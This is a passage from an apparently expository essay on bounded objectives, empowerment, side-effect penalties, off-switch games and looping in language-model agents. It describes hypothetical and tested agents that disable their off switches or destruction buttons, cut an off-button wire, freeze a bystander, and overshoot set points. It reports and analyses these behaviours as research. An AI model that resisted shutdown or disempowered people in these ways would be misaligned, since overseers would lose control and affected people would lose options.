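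Friston, Thornton and Clark answered the objection in 2012, and defenders of the principle have since repeated their main reply, which is that surprise depends on the agent's model. A creature whose model includes regular food, water and company would find it very surprising to be shut in a dark room. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* expresses this formally as the difference between minimising H[S], the entropy of the agent's states, and H[S|m], their entropy given a specific model m. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat, unlike a person, might expect to spend a long time in the dark.

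Suppose an agent's model gives darkness a probability of 10% at each step and light 90%. Each dark step then costs 3.3 bits of surprise and each light one 0.15, so the agent leaves. The reply works, but it makes the agent's expectations do the job of a set point. If an agent expects its temperature to follow a normal distribution around a target t with spread σ, its surprise (in natural logarithms) is

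(x − t)²/(2σ²) + a constant,

which is the squared penalty from before.

Somebody therefore has to choose the expectations and keep them fixed. Suppose the agent in the dark room learns from experience, and starts with expectations equivalent to having seen 1 dark step and 9 light ones. After 90 steps in the dark, it gives darkness a probability of 91%, and its surprise at staying there is only 0.14 bits per step. Evolution gave animals expectations that they can't unlearn in this way, but an artificial agent has only those that its designers or its training supply. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, had already used prior expectations to answer an earlier question from Thornton about how an agent can interpret ambiguous sensations.

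*Active Inference* accepts that what an agent minimises has to be assessed case by case, and quotes Friston and colleagues that the principle needs to be "unpacked carefully in each sphere of its application". This protects the principle from the objection, but the principle then predicts little until someone specifies the model. Avoiding a dark room is also not the same as exploring. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the two as separate questions, and an agent that expects comfort could settle in a pleasant, well-lit room and never leave.

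### BioBlue: bounded goals given to language models

The problems so far would affect even an agent that followed its objective perfectly. In *BioBlue* (September 2025, revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can follow a bounded objective at all. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple environments made only of text and numbers, with 10 runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the model saw the full history and replied with one or two whole numbers. It received a separate reward figure for each objective but no combined total.

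| Environment | The model's job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest potatoes steadily from a stock that regrows | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| One set point | Keep one level near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two set points | Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models pushed one level far above its target in some runs, or neglected one |
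| Two totals with diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step between two totals | Both models tended to put everything into one total |

In the first environment, the stock could hold up to 20 potatoes. The regrowth formula implies that a full stock can support a harvest of 5 per step indefinitely. In one run, GPT-4o mini correctly let the stock fill up first, but then repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 until the end, averaging 3 per step.

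In the set-point environments, a level changed at random and fell by about 1 per step on average, so the model had to add about 1 unit per step to keep the level steady. The model gained 1 point for each unit it added, and lost 10 points for each unit of deviation whenever the level was more than 10 from its target. If the level was too high, the model had to add nothing and wait. Both models managed this with one level but often failed with two, even though the levels didn't affect each other.

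In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second level when it was already too high. That level finished 227 units above its target. In another run, the model began increasing the amount it added to the second level by 5 units nearly every time. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, for a reward of 325, while the penalty for excess was more than 100,000 per step.

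In the last environment, the totals started at 110 and 120, and the reward for each was logarithmic, with an extra penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all 10 to the first total and finished with 1,076 and 154. By the paper's formula, this earned about 254 points from the logarithms, compared with 337 for an even split. The imbalance penalty in the last step alone was 460 points. Telling the models in the prompt that balance was beneficial improved the results but didn't prevent the failures. In one run with this prompt, GPT-4o mini was giving everything to the second total by step 6.

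Some imbalances had little effect on the reward. In one run where Claude 3.5 Haiku had the hint, it slightly favoured the first total throughout and finished with 659 and 571, which lowered its logarithmic reward by only about half a point.

These results call for caution. Both models were small, inexpensive ones from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified many of the failures by reading the logs by hand, and the paper gives examples but no failure rates. Some runs succeeded from start to finish. The prompts also told the models to "optimise for the best rewards" but not how to weigh the separate figures, which may have encouraged them to pursue the figure that rewarded consumption. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same figure was in the environment with one set point, where both models mostly succeeded.

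Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy patterns in their own recent actions, fall back on maximising when uncertain, or have learned from training rewards that add up objectives linearly. Copying would fit both the cycle of 2, 3 and 4 and the habit of adding 5 more each time. They present all of these as hypotheses and say that their evidence concerns behaviour, not its mechanism. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the tests on newer models, so it isn't clear whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length, would drift the same way.

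### Is the fault in the objective or in the agent?

The runaway behaviour in BioBlue came from the agents. The runs where it happened scored very badly on the stated objectives, so better objectives of the same kind would not have helped. A one-line program that added the shortfall whenever a level was low, and otherwise waited, could never have run away.

The other problems lie in the objectives, so they would remain even if the agent followed them faithfully. The robot with the water tank takes reading after reading because its objective makes each one worthwhile, and a quantilizer that works exactly as designed can still build up a 63% risk of disaster. A more capable agent would probably drift less, but it would also find more ways to secure its set points, which could make the problems with its objective worse.

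Bounded objectives still have an advantage over maximising when the target is slightly wrong, as with the plant that got half a litre too much. But they need a penalty for effort. BioBlue also suggests that a limit is more reliable when the surrounding software enforces it. In the environment with two totals, the program rejected any request for more than 10 units per step, so even the most lopsided runs stayed within that limit. The environment with two set points had no such check, and GPT-4o mini reached 325 there.

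## Whose options should an agent protect?

Most of the standards so far score the agent's own situation: its options, the variety of its futures, what it has learned, or how close its quantities are to their targets. Other people can lose a great deal without changing that score. Suppose the workshop in the four-door example has an off button, and a person presses it at random on one step in ten. The agent's choice has no effect on those steps, so its one-step empowerment is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. If the agent cuts the button's wire, it gains 0.2 bits and has the full 2, but the person loses the choice between on and off, which is worth 1 bit. An agent that maximised its own empowerment would cut the wire, because the formula leaves out the person's loss.

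An agent that valued options for their own sake would have no reason to stop acquiring them, and this is the main objection to giving an agent the goal of keeping its options open. People and agents with other goals mostly want money, access or freedom from interference as means, so they have a reason to stop once they have what they need. Some options take nothing from others. For example, a robot that learns to open jars doesn't stop anyone else from opening them. But one party's control over passwords, meeting rooms or off switches often reduces another's.

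### Control as an end in itself

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, go further and argue that even an ideal reward-maximiser would seek control directly, and not only as a means. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Self-AIXI is a version that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. In the paper's mathematics, an estimate of this agent's empowerment equals

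(information its actions carry about what follows) − (gap between its policy and the best policy).

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the estimate rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that getting better at earning reward also maximises empowerment.

The convergence result assumes that the agent gives the real environment some probability from the start, that it can represent good enough policies, and that it has unlimited time. A more serious problem is that closing the gap makes the estimate of empowerment accurate without increasing the empowerment itself. An agent in the closet has only one action, which it can predict perfectly, so the gap is zero, but so is its empowerment. The argument therefore doesn't show that AIXI would leave a state with little control for one with more. The paper reports no experiments.

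A narrower claim in the paper seems right. If two regions pay the same reward, an agent that cares only about reward may be indifferent between them, but one with a bonus for empowerment will choose the region it can control. This claim is enough to support the objection, which concerns agents whose designers gave them such a bonus.

### Charging the agent for side effects

Designers can leave the agent's task as it is and subtract a penalty when the agent reduces what else is possible. This saves them from having to list everything it shouldn't break. The total reward is then

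task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline),

where the *baseline* is a state to compare with, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and β sets how much the deviation matters.

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. But this measure gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. If an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, it receives no additional penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

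Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that depends on the size of the damage:

deviation = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0).

The sum runs over all N states, and R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the undiscounted version, R is the highest probability the agent can achieve of ever reaching s from x. Suppose the agent in the four-door example may wait in the hall, and waiting is the baseline. The agent can reach all 12 states, counting the hall, from there.

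| Door | States still reachable | Penalty for being unable to return | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closet | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Corridor | 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Workshop | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Noise room | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |

The noise room ties with the workshop because random moves eventually lead to every state in the noise room. If slower routes count for less, the workshop gets the lower penalty.

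Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R is the task reward, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ is the most the agent could go on to earn under extra reward function i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra reward functions can be random. The hope is that an agent still able to pursue many unrelated goals can also pursue the one its designers later decide they wanted. Spilled paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor.

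The formula penalises gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, which bears on the power objection. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding would let it obtain far more reward under almost any reward function, and AUP penalises that gain, whereas a penalty on losses alone would not. Amodei and colleagues had earlier considered penalising an agent's empowerment for a similar reason, but Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions.

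### Compared with what?

The baseline, the state with which the agent compares the present, matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop anything from changing, including changes that people want. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. They call this behavior *interference*.

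Comparing the actual world with one in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but creates another. In a second test, the belt carries a vase that will fall and break unless the agent lifts it off, and the agent gets a reward for doing so. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

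The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is then penalized once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But the baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is intact at first, and by the time it lands, doing nothing wouldn't save it. Designers can reduce this problem by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice.

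The simulation does not prevent every side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, inaction would lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no further reason to close the door. A baseline that runs from the beginning does give the agent a reason to close it.

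The 2018 paper recommends the stepwise baseline, while the 2020 paper, which shares several authors with it, recommends running the baseline from the start. In both examples the agent undoes its own effect. Undoing it is bad for the vase on the belt, because saving the vase was the task, but good for the door, because the draught was an accident. Neither baseline distinguishes these cases. Rewarding the agent for every step the rescued vase stays intact could fix the first case, but the designer would then have to foresee the problem, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

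### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five grid worlds, each built to test for one kind of mistake. In Options, the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner. In Damage, it could bump into a person. In Correction, it could disable its off-switch, and the best result was to accept shutdown without reaching the goal. Offset used the vase on the belt. In Interference, the agent could block a pallet on its way to a person. AUP used 30 random extra reward functions and received no information about what counted as a side effect.

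| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, baseline of never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, charging only for losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state as baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
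| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The version of relative reachability in this test used never acting as its baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure goals or states.

The agent that passed every test was a planner with a perfect model of its world, looking nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the Correction test. If an extra reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, staying on forever is worth 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the tests. But the learning agent compared disabling the off switch now with disabling it one step later, and those options differ by only 1. The planner compared staying on with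 being off, so the difference it calculated was close to 250.

The strength of the penalty, λ, also has to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn the extra rewards, and the penalty for this reduced the task reward from 1 to 1 − λ. That left 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, but with λ above 1 the agent never finished the task. Still, as few as five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effects, which suggests that an agent's ability to pursue one goal is often connected with its ability to pursue others.

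The future-task paper of 2020 gave these ideas a stronger justification. It argues that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent therefore gets a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. The bonus is the average of γⁿ over all states that could be a future goal, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that state.

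On its own, this bonus would make the agent take food from a person who is eating, because a later task might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy. In a world without chance, the real agent gets the smaller of its own value and the reference agent's value for each task. If the food would be gone under the baseline policy, tasks involving it add nothing to the bonus, so the agent gains no bonus by taking it. They prove that, in such worlds, following the baseline earns at least as much bonus as any other policy, so only its task can give the agent a reason to interfere. Their tests also used grid worlds. They leave open how to choose the baseline policy where "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning.

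These penalties all measure what the agent can still do. Suppose a robot tidies its owner's tools onto a shelf that only the robot can reach. The robot can put them back at any time, so no state has become unreachable for it and the penalty is small, even though the owner can no longer use any of the tools.

### Agents that give people options

An agent could instead try to increase the person's options. It would need to know what the person would be able to do, but not what the person wants. Du and colleagues (2020) built an early assistant on this idea. Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so the assistant used the variance of the final states that would result if the person acted at random, according to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). Variance is much easier to calculate, but it can't distinguish control from chance,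 so the noise room would score well on it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler count of the choices available to another agent. In one of their grid worlds, the other agent's goal was at the far end of a narrow passage. An assistant that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the entrance, because an agent has few choices inside a passage. When the assistant looked further ahead, it got out of the way.

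*Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”* discusses a post in which Jacob Cannell proposes empowering others as a general way to align AI. The proposal applies the instrumental convergence thesis to the people an AI is meant to help. Their goals differ and change, and the AI may model them badly. But if more options help with almost any long-term goal, an AI that gives people options will help them even when it is wrong about the details of their goals.

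The *Reaction* sums up two worries from other commenters. An AI might hold people still to preserve everything they could do, or it might forbid choices that reduce their options, such as going to live alone in the mountains. The first worry resembles the four-door example, where an agent that maximised its own potential empowerment would wait in the hall for ever if it could, and an agent that maximised a person's potential empowerment would try to keep the person there. Measuring the influence of what people actually do helps with the first worry, because someone who never acts has no influence, but not with the second.

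An unsigned reply in the same discussion concedes that the argument holds exactly only for someone who cares about the distant future as much as the present. It lists two other open problems: people care about one another, and somebody has to combine the interests of many people. The reply treats short-term wishes as the easy part, which the AI can learn by other means. Relying on other means weakens the proposal more than it seems to, because spending an evening or some savings on something enjoyable nearly always gives up options, and the AI would need to know when that is worth it.

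### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. These assistants often write a long block with one wrong guess, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

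The Empower method trains a coding assistant on programs that people have already written. It cuts a program at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of each piece of text that follows. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The training requires no ratings from people and no guess about their goals.

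In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The researchers also tested an assistant with 8 billion parameters, with another language model standing in for the programmer. Training the assistant with Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% compared with ordinary training on examples.

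This is good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them. It is weaker evidence about empowerment, because the method scores how predictable the text is, which only approximates empowerment. Predictable steps can also be important. A command that deletes old files may be easy to predict, but it can't be undone. That hardly matters when the programmer can reject every suggestion, but it would matter for an agent that runs commands itself.

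### Measuring human power by goals

Heitzig and Potham designed an objective for an AI that looks after people's power over the long run. They define a person's power as roughly the number of goals the person could achieve, in bits:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ.

The sum runs over possible goals g, V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted it, and ζ is a number above 1, set to 2 in the paper. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, so this measure puts more weight on reliability than empowerment does.

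V(g) also depends on what the person knows and how well they choose. An AI can therefore raise the person's power by labelling its buttons, keeping its promises and explaining things. The AI never tries to work out the person's actual goal.

In the only experiment, which was small, a simulated robot shared a grid with one person who couldn't open a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham derived the rest of their findings by analysing simple situations, and call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

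### When people want fewer options

A long menu can be worse than a short one if people choose badly from it. Heitzig and Potham show that their AI would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want and ζ is a number the designer has to choose. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the AI offers 19 options, and the person would get the one they wanted only 53% of the time. Raising ζ to 10 cuts the menu to two options and increases the success rate to 95%. The AI does avoid overwhelming people, but how far it does so depends on the designer's choice of ζ.

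People also give up options on purpose when they sign contracts, get married or delete accounts. Someone trying to stop gambling may ask a casino to ban them. Kreps assumed in an account of flexible choice that adding options to a menu never makes it worse, but this gambler prefers the smaller menu. An agent that only maximised the gambler's empowerment would refuse to help with the ban, or would undo it.

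One reply is that binding oneself is an option too, and an agent that never allows it takes that option away. Heitzig and Potham's AI follows roughly this reasoning. It asks for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command, since waiting leaves the decision open, but it eventually obeys, because otherwise the person would never have had the choice. In their simplest model, with a 10% error rate and a patient person, it asks twice. This respects the gambler's decision better than refusing would, although someone who wants to be stopped quickly may find the questions unhelpful.

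The agent is more protective when the danger is to the person's future power. It will hand over the means of self-harm only if it believes the person is rational enough and will most probably not use them. Many people would want that for a friend in a crisis, but the agent could apply the same rule to motorcycles, alcohol or mountaineering, using its own judgment.

### Helping one person at another's expense

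An assistant can also increase one person's options by reducing someone else's, even without intending or noticing it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work.

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues put three agents in a 5-by-5 grid: a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes to help the user. They calculated how much the bystander's actions influenced the state of the grid three steps later, and added this up over time. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the total is lower than with an assistant that acts at random. They trained assistants in 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other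 inferred the user's goal and helped with it.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: maximising user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: inferring user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both assistants were tested in the same layouts, so the large differences in the last two rows come from their objectives. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, it did so in nearly every world. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for the disturbance.

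Its better record doesn't mean it gave weight to the bystander's interests. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

The percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, not how much. They also depend on the baseline, as side-effect penalties do. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it didn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box. It wouldn't count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

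The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this with equal weights in 110 layouts, in 106 of which the original empowerment objective had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Someone has to decide how much help the user should give up, and the assistant needs to know what each bystander is able to do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

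Heitzig and Potham try to make such trade-offs fairer by giving more weight to people with little power. When each person can reliably choose among some number of options, their AI tries to keep the sum of

1/(number of options)

over all the people as low as possible. Suppose Ann and Bob have two options each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI took away one of Ann's options and gave Bob a million, the sum would be just over 1, which is worse. No gain for Bob can make up for the loss of Ann's last real choice, and Heitzig and Potham chose the formula for this reason.

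The protection fails when a second person benefits. If Ann, Bob and Carol have two options each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. Leaving Ann with one option and giving the others ten each lowers it to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so the AI would prefer to do this. A strict rule against leaving anyone with only one option would prevent it, but would also let one person block a large benefit to everybody else. The formula doesn't provide a way to settle this kind of disagreement, which people also have about laws and taxes.

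### Letting a person decide

An agent that protects human options may still prevent people from switching it off, even if it has no interest in its own power. Heitzig and Potham find that their AI would usually leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because it could no longer help once destroyed. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too.

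Another approach makes the agent uncertain about what people want. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) uses a small example to examine when such a machine would let a person switch it off.

Suppose an agent is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6 to a person. If the agent takes the action, the average result is ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1. If it drops the idea, the result is 0. If it proposes the action and the person knows which case is real, the person allows it when it is worth +4 and switches the agent off when it is worth −6, so the average result is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = +2. The agent therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, even if it places no special value on the switch. Economists call the 2-point gain an option value, because it comes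 from choosing after learning the answer instead of before.

The gain depends on the agent's doubt. If it is certain that the action is worth +4, it gets 4 by acting and also 4 by asking someone who never makes mistakes. If it is certain of −6, it drops the idea and gets 0 either way. The gain also depends on the person. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, in either case. At equal odds, asking is then worth

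½ × 4(1 − e) − ½ × 6e = 2 − 5e,

which falls to zero when the person is wrong 40% of the time. A person who can't tell the cases apart, and so always says yes or always says no, adds nothing at all.

| Agent's confidence that the action is worth +4 | Deciding alone | Asking someone who never errs | Asking someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 3.18 |
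| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 3.56 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |

An agent that is 99% confident should act without asking someone who is right nine times in ten. Asking even a perfect adviser would gain it only 0.06, so a slightly annoying interruption would be enough reason not to ask.

This is sensible if the agent's confidence is justified, but the off switch matters most when it isn't. An agent that learns from experience becomes more certain over time, and if the goals it considers don't include the right one, it can become certain of a wrong one. Turner and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Carey on this need to describe the possible goals correctly, and they present AUP as a way to get an agent to accept correction without a correct description. The agent also needs a fair estimate of how often people err, and a capable agent may come to think, rightly or wrongly, that they err more often than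 it does.

Heitzig and Potham keep their AI permanently uncertain about what a person wants by never letting it form beliefs about the person's goals. It plans as though any possible goal might come up at any time. That keeps it responsive to people who change their minds, but after someone has asked for tea every morning for a year, it still prepares just as carefully for coffee.

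## Why do language-model agents repeat themselves and get stuck?

An agent can have a sensible goal and a clear way forward and still repeat itself. In one test, a language model had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for a server it hadn't yet visited and got the coordinates of one. Later it ran the same search twice more and got the same coordinates, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as an identical repeat of an earlier tool call that returns the same result.

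Other researchers use the word for different failures. A model can repeat a passage of text while it reasons. Two agents can keep replying to each other after they have nothing left to discuss. The program around a model can keep calling it because nobody wrote an effective stopping rule. A cap on the number of calls would end a runaway program, but it wouldn't help a model that can't find the next step in a proof.

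### How repetition can feed itself

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the text before it, including the model's own output. Patterns in ordinary text tend to continue, so once a sentence has appeared three times, a fourth is quite a good prediction. Each repetition can therefore make the next more likely. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggested similar self-copying as one cause of the runaway amounts in BioBlue.

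Suppose a model has a 1 in 4 chance of breaking off after its first repetition, 1 in 9 after its second, 1 in 16 after its third, and so on. Its chance of never breaking off is

¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = ½.

The model can stop at any point, but half the time it never does. If its chance of stopping had stayed at 1 in 4 for each repetition, it would have stopped within ten repetitions 94% of the time.

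Repeated actions seem to have at least partly different causes. Chen and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on CodeGym, a set of programming problems that an agent solves through tool calls. At 150 points where the model had looped, they deleted the record of the earlier call from its history. The model repeated the call 53.3% of the time without the record and 16.5% with it. If the model had simply been copying the record, deleting it should have made the repeat less likely. The record mostly worked as a reminder that the model had already made the call.

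### When the next step is hard to learn

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) offers another explanation, based on what a model failed to learn in training. The study tested several open reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, on problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. All the models looped at low *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Within a family, smaller models looped more. Models trained to imitate a larger model's output looped far more than the larger model, and most models looped more on harder problems.

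The proposed mechanism is a kind of risk aversion. When a step that makes progress is harder to learn than restating an earlier fact, the model gives relatively more probability to restating. Sampling at a low temperature exaggerates the difference.

Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to restating a fact and 10% to each of seven other continuations, only one of which is right. Sampling at temperature T makes each probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the original probability.

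| Temperature | Restates the fact | Takes the right step | Takes a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Restating a fact adds nothing new, so the model faces much the same choice again. At temperature 0 it restates the fact forever. At temperature 1 it soon does something else, but it is six times as likely to take a wrong step as the right one. So randomness can end this kind of loop, but it doesn't supply what the model failed to learn.

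### Training that narrows behaviour

Reinforcement learning can make repetition worse by reducing the variety of a model's attempts. In many current methods, the model tries the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, training reinforces the two successes, but if all four fail in the same way and score 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them.

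Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, summarise RAGEN, a 2025 study that identified an "Echo Trap" in multi-turn reinforcement learning. RAGEN attributed the trap to sudden drops in the variation between rewards and to spikes in the size of the training updates. Chen and colleagues had a related problem on CodeGym. Even when they rewarded the model at each step for matching a known correct action, only 2.7% of groups of attempts contained differences that training could use.

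Dupty and colleagues also give examples of trained agents getting stuck in loops in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. One agent repeated an invalid action and got the same error message until it ran out of steps. Another went back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. These examples don't establish that training caused the loops, since an untrained model might have done the same.

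### Lost history

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history gets too long, the surrounding software usually replaces the older part with a summary, and the agent may lose track of what it has already tried. Chen and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-8B looped at least once in a CodeGym run:

| What the model could see of its past | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|
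| Full history | 29.0% |
| Summary once the history passed 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summary once it passed 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Older history cut off at 4,096 tokens, with no summary | 65.3% |

They also picked 300 points in other runs before seeing what the model would do next. The model immediately repeated its latest tool call 3.3% of the time when that call was on record and 48.8% of the time when it was not.

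This is strong evidence that missing history causes loops, but there are other causes. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Adding an explicit list of past actions to the summaries didn't help much, and one version raised the share of runs with loops to 62.7%. Summarising made almost no difference for Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, which looped in 44.0% of runs with the full history and 43.7% with summaries.

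More history can even make an agent worse. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing how agents improve or stall as they work, compared agents that could see all their earlier steps with agents that saw only the task and the present situation. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling through the ice, several open models did better without the earlier steps. *TIDE* suggests that irrelevant detail interferes with reasoning. An agent in FrozenLake can work out a route without waiting for new information, so it needs memory less than the server-counting agent did.

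### How often do current models loop?

*TIDE* measures an agent's *loop ratio*, the share of its actions that repeat a cycle it has just completed. If a robot moves left, right, left and right again, it returns to where it started twice. Only the second return counts, because the first may have been useful exploration. The loop ratio is therefore 2 actions out of 4, or 50%. An action that leaves everything unchanged also counts as a cycle.

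The table gives loop ratios for some of the 17 models tested. In BlocksWorld the agent stacks blocks, and in WebShop it searches a simulated online shop for a product.

| Model | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.8% | 32.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1.0% | 37.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.0% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
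| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.0% | 63.3% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0% | 0.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In most of the comparisons in *TIDE*, larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. *TIDE* concludes that they do so consistently, but in FrozenLake the larger Qwen and Llama models looped more. Looping less also doesn't guarantee success. In FrozenLake, Llama-3.1-8B looped much less than Qwen3-30B but solved 12% of the tasks, compared with 61% for Qwen3-30B.

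Strong models can still get stuck in loops, despite the near-zero figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues found loops in Gemini models from 2026. On CodeGym, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of runs with its full history and 34.3% with summaries. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger a summary, the share rose from 33.1% with full history to 61.9% with summaries.

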